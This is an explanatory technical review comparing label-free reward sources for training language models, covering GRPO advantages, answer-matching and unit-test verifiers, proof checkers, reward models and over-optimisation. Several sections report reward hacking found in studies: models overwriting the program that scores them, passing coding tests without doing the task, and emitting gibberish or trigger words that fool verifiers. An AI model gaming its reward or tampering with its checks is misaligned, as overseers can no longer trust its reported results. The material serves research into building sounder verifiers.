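# Label-free reinforcement learning for language models: rule verifiers, reward models, confidence, semantic entropy, majority vote and discussion compared

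## What does a reward do in training, and what counts as label-free?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. For mathematics, the score is usually 1 if the model's final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it does not.

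A label is a reference answer, or a human judgement about which output is right or better. Reference answers take experts time to write, and for some questions nobody has one. Label-free methods instead derive the reward from the result of running a program, the model's own probabilities, agreement among its answers, or the criticism that several models give one another.

### From a reward to an update

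The language model under training is the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. For a prompt x the policy defines a probability for every possible output y, and it builds an output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One complete output sampled this way is a rollout. The reward r(x, y) is the number that the rollout earns. A common training objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

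Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over rollouts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model before training. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the known solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose correct outputs start with 37.5% of the probability, β is 1, and only correct outputs earn a reward of 1. The best policy then gives them 62%. A smaller β moves that share closer to 100%. An output with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so the reward can only shift probability among outputs that the model could already produce.

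Many recent systems leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to zero, and He et al. also train without the penalty by default. Leaving it out matters more when the reward is unreliable, because no other term in the objective keeps the policy near the model it started from.

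The usual algorithm in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO removes that network and instead compares rollouts on the same question. One GRPO step works as follows.

1. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for each question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, *DAPO* 16, and He and colleagues 8.
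2. The scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward r_i.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the change. At the common setting of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012.

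Suppose a question's true answer is 12 and the policy produces eight rollouts, of which three end in 12, four in 15 and one in 9. Under the true label, three rollouts get a reward of 1 and five get 0, so the mean is 0.375. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared differences by the full group size, which here gives √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gives +1.21 and −0.72, so the signs stay the same.

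The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Rewards of +1 and −1, which *DAPO* uses, would produce the same advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread removes any shift or change of scale. Under GRPO, a reward only has to separate rollouts on the same question, not measure quality on an absolute scale. The arithmetic also doesn't depend on where the rewards came from, so if a faulty scorer rewarded 15, the same formula would push the policy towards 15.

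### When every rollout gets the same reward

If all eight rollouts had ended in 12, or all eight in 15, every reward would equal the mean and every numerator would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so implementations add a small constant to keep the division defined, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its account of the algorithm. Every advantage would then be zero, and the reward would contribute nothing to the update. If the objective includes a KL penalty, that penalty can still pull the policy back towards the reference model.

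This happens often when questions are very easy or very hard. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, about 92% of eight-rollout groups contain no correct answer. *DAPO* discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full. Adding this filter, the last in a cumulative series of changes, raised the score on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong American secondary-school students) from 42 to 50 points. However, the filter requires extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a question needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 samples to produce both a success and a failure, where p is the chance of success. That is 3 samples when p is 50% and about 100 when p is 1%.

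Nearly uniform groups have the opposite effect. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, twice that of a correct rollout in the running example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. This is a drawback for label-free rewards, since a single mistaken score in an otherwise uniform group has a large effect on the policy update.

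When the reward comes from a vote among the rollouts, a question stops contributing to training once the policy answers it unanimously, because every rollout earns the same reward. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives rewards from discussion among several models. Because the models' prompts differ from one turn to the next, it normalises rewards across a whole batch of experience rather than within a group. Identical rewards on one question can therefore still change the policy.

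### How researchers score the result

Four measures recur in the experiments. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single output is correct, and papers estimate it in two ways. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 16 responses per question for its main results and averages their accuracy. This is also called avg@16, or avg@k for k samples. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy decoding, which produces one answer per question by taking the most probable token at every step. Scores reported as pass@1 are therefore not always the same quantity. The difference is largest on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one greedy answer changes the score by 3.3 points. *DAPO* therefore runs the test 32 times and reports avg@32.

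The measure maj@k asks whether the most frequent answer among k samples is correct. With pass@k, one correct answer among the k is enough. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator for pass@k. Draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the pool are all wrong. The eight rollouts give these values:

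| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, as avg@8 | 3/8 | 37.5% |
| maj@8 | the most frequent answer is 15 | 0% |
| pass@2 | 1 − 10/28 | 64% |
| pass@4 | 1 − 5/70 | 93% |

Chen and colleagues found that substituting the measured pass@1 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k consistently underestimates pass@k. For k = 2, it gives 61% instead of 64%. Their own formula holds only if the n samples are independent draws from the model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that evaluators violate this condition when they count test cases as if they were attempts.

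The scores in the table can change independently of one another. A policy that shifted all its probability to 12 would score 100% on every row, while one that shifted it all to 15 would score zero, even though it began with a 93% chance of giving at least one correct answer in four tries. He and colleagues point out that a high pass@k means little on multiple-choice tests when k is large, because guessing alone brings it close to 100%.

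### What a method may take from people

Human work can enter training at several points, and "label-free" usually refers to only one of them. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, needs questions, reasoning traces (the written-out steps) and final answers. Reinforcement learning with an answer key needs only questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues use the letters q, r and a to show which of the three were used to train each model in their results, and they mark their own method with only q, for questions.

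*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the questions as well. Its model invents small programming tasks, for example a program and an input whose output the solver must predict, and a Python interpreter runs the code to find the right result. Training still uses a reference answer for each task, but it comes from the interpreter rather than a person.

Preferences are another kind of label. A person picks the better of two outputs, without having to write the right answer, and a reward model learns to predict such choices. Reward models can also learn from graded scores. Either way, a human judgement enters the reward, even if the reward model later scores millions of outputs that no person has seen.

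Labels can also enter through the models a method uses, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues. Their reward depends on grouping answers that mean the same, and for free-form questions a fine-tuned helper model of 1.5 billion parameters does the grouping. They argue that the helper only decides whether two answers match, never whether either is correct. That distinction is fair, but the helper's ability to match answers comes from supervised training. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model, whose pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from an instruction-tuned model. Base models from Meta's Llama 3 series needed supervised fine-tuning before the same method would work; without it, they gave inconsistent answers and failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data explains the difference.

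The choice of questions mattered too. The filter for free-form training kept only questions with a reference answer of fewer than 129 characters and removed any that mentioned a proof. The reward did not use those answers, but the filter had already removed most of the questions that lack a short, settled answer, where a label-free reward would be most useful. Xue and colleagues likewise start with an instruction-tuned model and choose their mathematics and coding questions by difficulty rating.

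Researchers accept these compromises because labels are scarce where models most need them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that marking proofs by hand takes longer as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. A proof also has no final number to compare with an answer key. Even questions with definite answers need preparation. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that each answer became an integer. Where the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the rewritten problem asked for a + b + c. He and colleagues argue that once a model matches the experts in a field, reliable labels for the field's hardest questions become increasingly infeasible to obtain.

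### External does not mean labelled

Xue and colleagues sort earlier methods by the source of the reward. External rewards come from rule-based verifiers and reward models. Intrinsic rewards come from the model itself: its confidence in its own tokens, the spread of meanings across its answers (semantic entropy), or a majority vote that stands in for the answer key. They put their own discussion-based reward in a third category, interaction, but their abstract calls the discussion rewards "intrinsic", so the boundary is not firm.

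Whether a reward uses information from outside the policy is a separate question from whether people had to supply labels, although the scheme may suggest that external rewards need labels. He et al. consider only rewards that require no human labels, and divide them into intrinsic and external groups. The intrinsic group includes confidence and agreement among rollouts. The external group includes running code, checking a formal proof by machine, and predicting the next words of unlabelled text, where the text itself shows whether the prediction was right.

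| | People supply labels | No human labels in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| External reward | answer key; reward model trained on human preferences | code execution; formal proof checker; unlabelled text |
| Intrinsic reward | only indirectly, through the starting model or the choice of questions | confidence; semantic entropy; majority vote |

Some systems change category during development. He and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath-V2* as a label-free external method, because a model trained to find faults in proofs provides the reward. But Shao and colleagues first trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They also used further expert scores to train a second model that checks the verifier's criticisms. Automatic labelling replaced the human markers only in the last two rounds of training, which still built on the earlier human scores.

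He and colleagues also count self-verification as external, including an experiment in which the policy judges its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. They argue that checking a sum is easier than finding one. That may well make the reward more accurate, but the judgement still comes from the policy, which can misread an expression when solving a puzzle and misread it again when checking the solution. A short program that evaluates the same expression adds outside information and also needs no human label.

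## When can a fixed rule check the output, and what does it miss?

A rule verifier is a program that reads an output and returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It applies the same rule throughout training and takes little compute to run. But it needs something to check the output against, which people often have to supply.

| Type of check | What people supply | What a pass establishes |
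|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | a reference answer for each question | the final answer equals the reference |
| Unit tests | tests for each programming task | the code gives the expected results on the tested inputs |
| Proof checker | a formal statement of each theorem | the proof establishes that statement |
| Puzzle rule or numerical check | one checking program for a whole type of task | the answer meets the conditions in the question |

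### Matching a final answer

For a mathematics question, the prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer inside a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The verifier then works in stages:

1. It finds the box and copies out the contents.
2. It normalises the text, for example by removing extra spaces.
3. It compares the result with the reference answer, character by character.
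4. If the characters differ, a more elaborate verifier compares the two as numbers, within a small tolerance, and then as algebra. A symbolic algebra program can establish that 12/36 equals 1/3, or that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

Each stage can go wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, then used four widely used verifiers to compare each rewrite with its original. Any rejection was therefore a false negative, a correct answer marked wrong. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and the two lowest figures came from two settings of the same software library. Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of them, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection.

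Xin also found a false positive, a wrong answer that passes. One verifier allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted a number that was off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, but never when it was smaller. The audit locates the faults but doesn't measure how much they matter in practice, because Xin did no training and real outputs will contain these odd forms less often than the rewrites did.

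Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed error rates on real outputs in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 model responses, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people checked GPT-4o's judgements on 1,000 examples and agreed with it closely. On responses from a strong reasoning model, over 99% of the answers that each of three rule verifiers accepted were correct, except on one dataset where one verifier fell just below that. Their recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was lower, averaging 86% for a simple string matcher and 92% to 93% for the two that could parse LaTeX.

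The rejected answers include 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the symbol for choosing 4 items from n. On a dataset of general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Recall also fell as the responding models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rules misjudging answers to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve.

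### Running tests and checking proofs

A correct program can be written in many ways, so the verifier runs the code instead of matching its text. A person or another model writes unit tests, each with an input and the expected result. The code gets a reward of 1 if it passes them all. Passing shows only that the code works on the tested inputs. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105.

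*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the effects of thin test coverage. Expanding the tests of another coding benchmark 80-fold lowered models' pass@k by up to 19% to 29%. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks. Having a language model write more tests is not a dependable remedy, because 62% of the model-written tests in the same audit were defective and rejected the reference solution.

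Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Nobody has to supply a proof or a final answer, but somebody has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and the kernel does not check whether the translation is right. If a mistranslated statement begins "for every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3", any conclusion follows because no such number exists, and a model can earn the reward with a valid proof that does not solve the original problem.

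Errors like this are common enough to matter. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and raised 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified. The findings included theorems that were vacuously true and theorems that were false as written. Translation into Lean can introduce errors, especially when a model does the translating, as in AlphaProof, which trained on millions of automatically formalised problems. The statement by He et al. that a Lean checker "does not hallucinate" is therefore true of the kernel but not of the translation.

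### Tasks that need no answer key

Some questions contain everything needed to check an answer. In a Countdown puzzle, the player must combine a few given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 18, one solution is 3 × 4 + 6. A program can check this without a reference solution by confirming that the expression uses each number exactly once and evaluates to 18.

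Answers to puzzles like this are harder to generate than to verify. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions to search (many of them equivalent). Checking any one of them takes a single calculation. Another example, from He and colleagues, is integration. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a computer can test a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at sampled points. Agreement is strong evidence but not proof, because two different functions can match at every sampled point.

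People still have to write the checking program, but only once for each type of task, and a model may be able to write it instead. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a policy proposed counterexamples in algebra and number theory, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each theorem. An author with graduate training in the relevant areas judged 177 of the policy's outputs by hand and traced no mistake to a faulty program. Testing the programs this way still took human work, but 177 judgements is far fewer than one label for each of several thousand training prompts.

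No fixed rule can check most of what people want from a language model. A short program cannot evaluate a history essay, a medical explanation or a proof in ordinary prose. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) points out that developers often exclude even mathematics questions if their answers are hard to verify, so the policy gets no practice on them.

### What a wrong verdict does to training

False negatives and false positives affect the update differently. Take the earlier example of eight rollouts, of which three end in the correct answer, 12. If one of the three writes the answer as "twelve" and the verifier rejects it, the two accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected one gets −0.58, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. If the verifier rejects all three, every reward is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. If it accepts all three and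 also accepts the rollout ending in 9, all four get +1, and the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

Xu and colleagues measured the loss from false negatives. They collected 226,000 responses that a common rule verifier had rejected. 38.5% of these rejected responses were correct, counting only those that two separate language models both judged correct. During training, the verifier found no correct rollout for half of the questions in a batch, but the true figure was about 35%. Roughly one question in seven therefore gave no training signal even though the policy had solved it at least once. The gap was widest early in training, when successes on hard questions are rare.

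Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when errors strike at random. Let TPR be the chance that a correct rollout earns the reward and FPR the chance that a wrong one does. Then

J = TPR − FPR

is the difference in average reward between correct and wrong rollouts. Under GRPO, the difference in average advantage is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.85, so training should be only a little slower than with a perfect one. In the theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy if training goes on long enough.

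Experiments support this result's prediction about the direction of learning better than its prediction about final accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. But training runs have a fixed length, so slower learning can lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the model finished at 16.0 points when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. In another study in their survey, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

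Real verifiers make systematic errors. They reject the same format or accept the same trick every time, and the policy can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by planting one fault at a time in a perfect verifier for sums with decimals. With no fault planted, the two models trained improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

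Deliberately introduced false negatives mostly slowed training. When the verifier rejected a common way of laying out the answer, the model stopped using that layout and then learned normally. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only slowed training. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't avoid rejection by changing how it writes its answers, so it learns nothing in that subject.

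False positives deliberately added to the reward did lasting damage. In one run, any output containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward. The model learned to open with it, nearly every rollout scored 1, and accuracy stalled at 64%. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python-like code, which it could not run, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well outputs containing the rewarded word score under the true reward. Answers beginning with "Certainly" still contained sound arithmetic, but the code-like answers were usually wrong, so rewarding them replaced behaviour that worked.

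The error rate at the start of training poorly predicted the results. A verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one led to a plateau, while one that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but gave worse results. The starting value of J is also a poor predictor, because the false positive rate rises as the policy learns the trigger. Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

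A correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning is another kind of false positive. If a rollout makes two mistakes that cancel out and still ends in 12, GRPO raises the probability of every token in it, including the mistakes. Better answer matching cannot catch this, because the answer does match. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models must find a general rule that sorts examples into classes, but the verifier checks only the resulting class labels. After reinforcement learning, one model listed the labels one by one instead of giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

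### Using a model as the answer checker

A language model used as a checker can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without a specific rule for it. It still compares the output with a reference answer, so it needs the same labels as a rule does. A learned preference scorer, covered in the next section, needs no reference answer for each question. Huang and colleagues applied the rule first and gave a model only the answers that the rule had rejected. The model could therefore recover correct answers, but any wrong answer it accepted was a new false positive.

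Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of this reward. The mathematics scores below are averages over six tests. The science score is from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. General-verifier is an existing 1.5-billion-parameter checker, and R1-Distill-Verifier is a checker of the same size that they fine-tuned.

| Reward during training | Mathematics, first dataset | Mathematics, second dataset | General science |
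|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| rule only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| rule, then R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The first checker helped most in science, where the rule missed the most correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* shows a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from having a small model re-examine rejected answers, which adds 6% to the time per training step. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule with 13 model-based checkers and also concludes that a strong model matters most when answers are hard to verify.

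Fine-tuning made R1-Distill-Verifier, in the last row of the table, more accurate on a fixed set of answers than the model it started from. But when it supplied the reward for training a policy, that reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The table reports the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't show that this run's accuracy later collapsed.

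Huang and colleagues then tried 13 such tricks on a range of checkers. One general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 78% of the wrong answers that used one of the tricks. Larger models were usually harder to fool. The most robust checker was xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning and accepted at most about 1% in each of the main categories. When the researchers used its 3-billion-parameter version in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This result supports using that design for answer checking, though it comes from one policy on one dataset.

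A checker can also have a weakness that the policy never exploits in training. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model behind R1-Distill-Verifier was fooled by many of the same tricks, yet the policy did not use them, and the run reached the best average on the first mathematics dataset, 57.3. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the tricks. If they are right, a run without exploitation by a small policy is weak evidence that a larger one would not exploit the same checker.

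### Code written to pass the tests

Code can pass unit tests by luck or by gaming them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the first kind. It compares two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on 250 MBPP tasks, one with the original tests and one with the larger MBPP+ set, using five random seeds for each. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions finished only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, about 48% were actually wrong; in the rest, the stricter tests were at fault or the case was unclear.

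The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problem. The untrained model already made the same errors, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. So a short training run with weak tests does not necessarily corrupt a small model, provided the model can't easily find a trick to pass them. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

Gaming is more likely when the policy can access the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe runs by Wu and Tang in which a model could overwrite the program that scored it. By the end, the model overwrote the program in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues first had six models imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this sort of cheating. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat.

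Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same behaviour in 2025 in the company's own reasoning models, which learned during training to pass coding tests without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same year that a model that learns to cheat this way can go on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

Making the scoring programs harder to tamper with can prevent some exploits. In one set of tasks where models used software tools, it cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate unchanged. But these repairs have to be made for each environment, and they only close known loopholes.

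### When the policy checks its own answer

If checking is much easier than solving, a model might be able to check its own solutions. He et al. tested this on Countdown puzzles with two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for validation. The model proposed an expression, and a second prompt then asked it to check the numbers, operators and result and answer true or false. That answer was the reward. For comparison, one run rewarded confidence instead, using trajectory-level entropy (the average log-probability of the output tokens). Another used an oracle, a program that evaluates the expression correctly.

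Self-verification reached much higher validation accuracy than the confidence reward with both models. Its reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that received the reward the oracle would have given, dropped at around step 200. He and colleagues interpret the drop as an attempt by the policy to exploit the verifier. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward rose throughout.

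The rising true reward is better evidence here than a reward accuracy above 0.5, which is hard to interpret on its own. If a policy were right 80% of the time, a judge that approved every answer would have a reward accuracy of 0.8 but give the policy no training signal.

The wording of the second prompt also affected learning. Its first version listed four checks. Its second version called the model a strict verifier, told it not to look for its own solution, and told it to answer false immediately if the expression was missing or invalid. The 1.7B base model learned only with the second version. The instruction-trained model of the same size learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and ending above 80%. Self-verification needed no labels for the puzzles, but it worked more reliably in the model already trained to follow instructions.

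These results bear on whether He and colleagues are right to class self-verification as an external reward. One argument for doing so is that the prompt contains the puzzle's numbers and target, so the judge can check the arithmetic instead of relying on its confidence. But He and colleagues also argue that external rewards scale because a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable whatever the policy learns. Unlike a calculator, a judge whose usefulness depends on how a prompt is phrased lacks that property.

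Self-verification is more accurately described as an intrinsic reward, because the verdict still comes from the policy. It works well where the model can check answers easily, and Countdown is close to an ideal case. Tasks with no checking program are a harder test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of model verifiers that judged solutions without a reference answer. As the models writing the solutions got stronger, the share of wrong solutions that one verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. That verifier also rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

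## What does a reward model add, and how does it fail?

A reward model can score outputs that no rule verifier can check, such as essays and medical explanations. It learns what a good output looks like from earlier judgements, usually people's choices between two outputs. Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How preferences become a score

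To build a reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that gives a single number r(x, y), and train it to predict people's choices. The standard formula goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing one output over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

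Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. If the preferred output scores 1 higher, the model predicts a 73% chance that it would be chosen, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the predicted chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the preferred output's score and lowers the other's in both cases, but pushes 2.7 times as hard in the second.

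Adding 10 to every score would change none of these predictions, so a score is only meaningful relative to other scores. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is riskier. A reward model rarely gives two rollouts exactly the same score, so eight equally good essays might differ by a few hundredths of a point, and the division makes their advantages as large as if the essays differed greatly in quality.

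### Four kinds of scorer and the labels they need

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a finished output, from process reward models, which score each reasoning step. A process reward model can therefore penalise mistakes even when they cancel out and the final answer is correct. It requires more labelling, because a ten-step solution needs ten judgements. Developers can estimate step scores automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer, but this again requires an answer key.

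A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or names the better output. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) distinguishes general models that receive only a judging prompt from models fine-tuned to judge. Prompting requires no new labels, but fine-tuning can require many. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO on 262,834 examples, with each pair shown in both orders. Its largest reward was for ranking a pair correctly, so the preference labels served as an answer key. In 78% of groups, every sampled verdict chose the same output. The developers therefore added a reward for scores close to the labelled ones, and stopped dividing by the standard deviation to avoid magnifying small differences.

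Rubric-based judges break quality into a list of criteria for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, then adds up the absolute weights of the good properties the output has and the bad properties it avoids. The reward is that total divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 for stating the daily limit, 3 for advising urgent care after an overdose and −2 for an invented statistic. An answer that states the limit, omits the advice and invents nothing earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

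| Scorer | What it returns | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | one number per output | preference pairs or graded outputs |
| Process reward model | one number per step | a judgement of each step, or an answer key to estimate it |
| Generative judge | a written assessment and a verdict | none beyond the model's earlier training if only prompted; preference labels if fine-tuned |
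| Rubric-based judge | yes or no on each criterion | a rubric for each prompt, from an expert or another model |

### What the scores are good for

Open-ended work would often have no reward without a learned scorer, and training against one improves policies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 54.1 on nine tests, most of which have checkable answers. Their best run against a reward model scored above 60.3, the score of a related model trained on the same preference data without a reward model. For open-ended work, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model against a rubric-based judge. This raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria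 from physicians.

*RewardBench 2* tests how well scorers judge outputs. On most questions the scorer must find the one good output among four, so guessing gives 25%. The leader, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a prompted judge, averaged 79.5. Gemini did better in mathematics, scoring 89.8 against the Skywork model's 77.6. Both scored well below their averages when the output had to obey an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, with the Skywork model at 66.3 and Gemini at 61.9. A short program can check that kind of instruction perfectly, so a rule is still the better reward wherever one exists.

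Adding tools to a judge has not clearly helped. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges that work as agents with judges that only reason, and finds no consistent advantage. Only one of the agentic judges clearly beat the others on RM-Bench, which uses subtle errors and cosmetic polish to test whether a scorer rewards substance over style (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026). On a second benchmark, strong ordinary judges matched or slightly beat the best agentic one.

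A good benchmark score is also a less reliable guide to training than it might seem. Across 113 scorers, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance in best-of-N sampling, in which the scorer picks from 16 finished outputs and the policy never changes. In PPO training, however, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped because they were built on a different starting model from the policy. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model rather than download the model itself.

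### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic measurement of how a reward model fails when a language model is trained against it. Because human judgements are expensive, the experiment used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. The experiment had four steps.

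1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.
3. A policy was optimised against a proxy, through either PPO or best-of-n sampling.
4. The gold model scored the results.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

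best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

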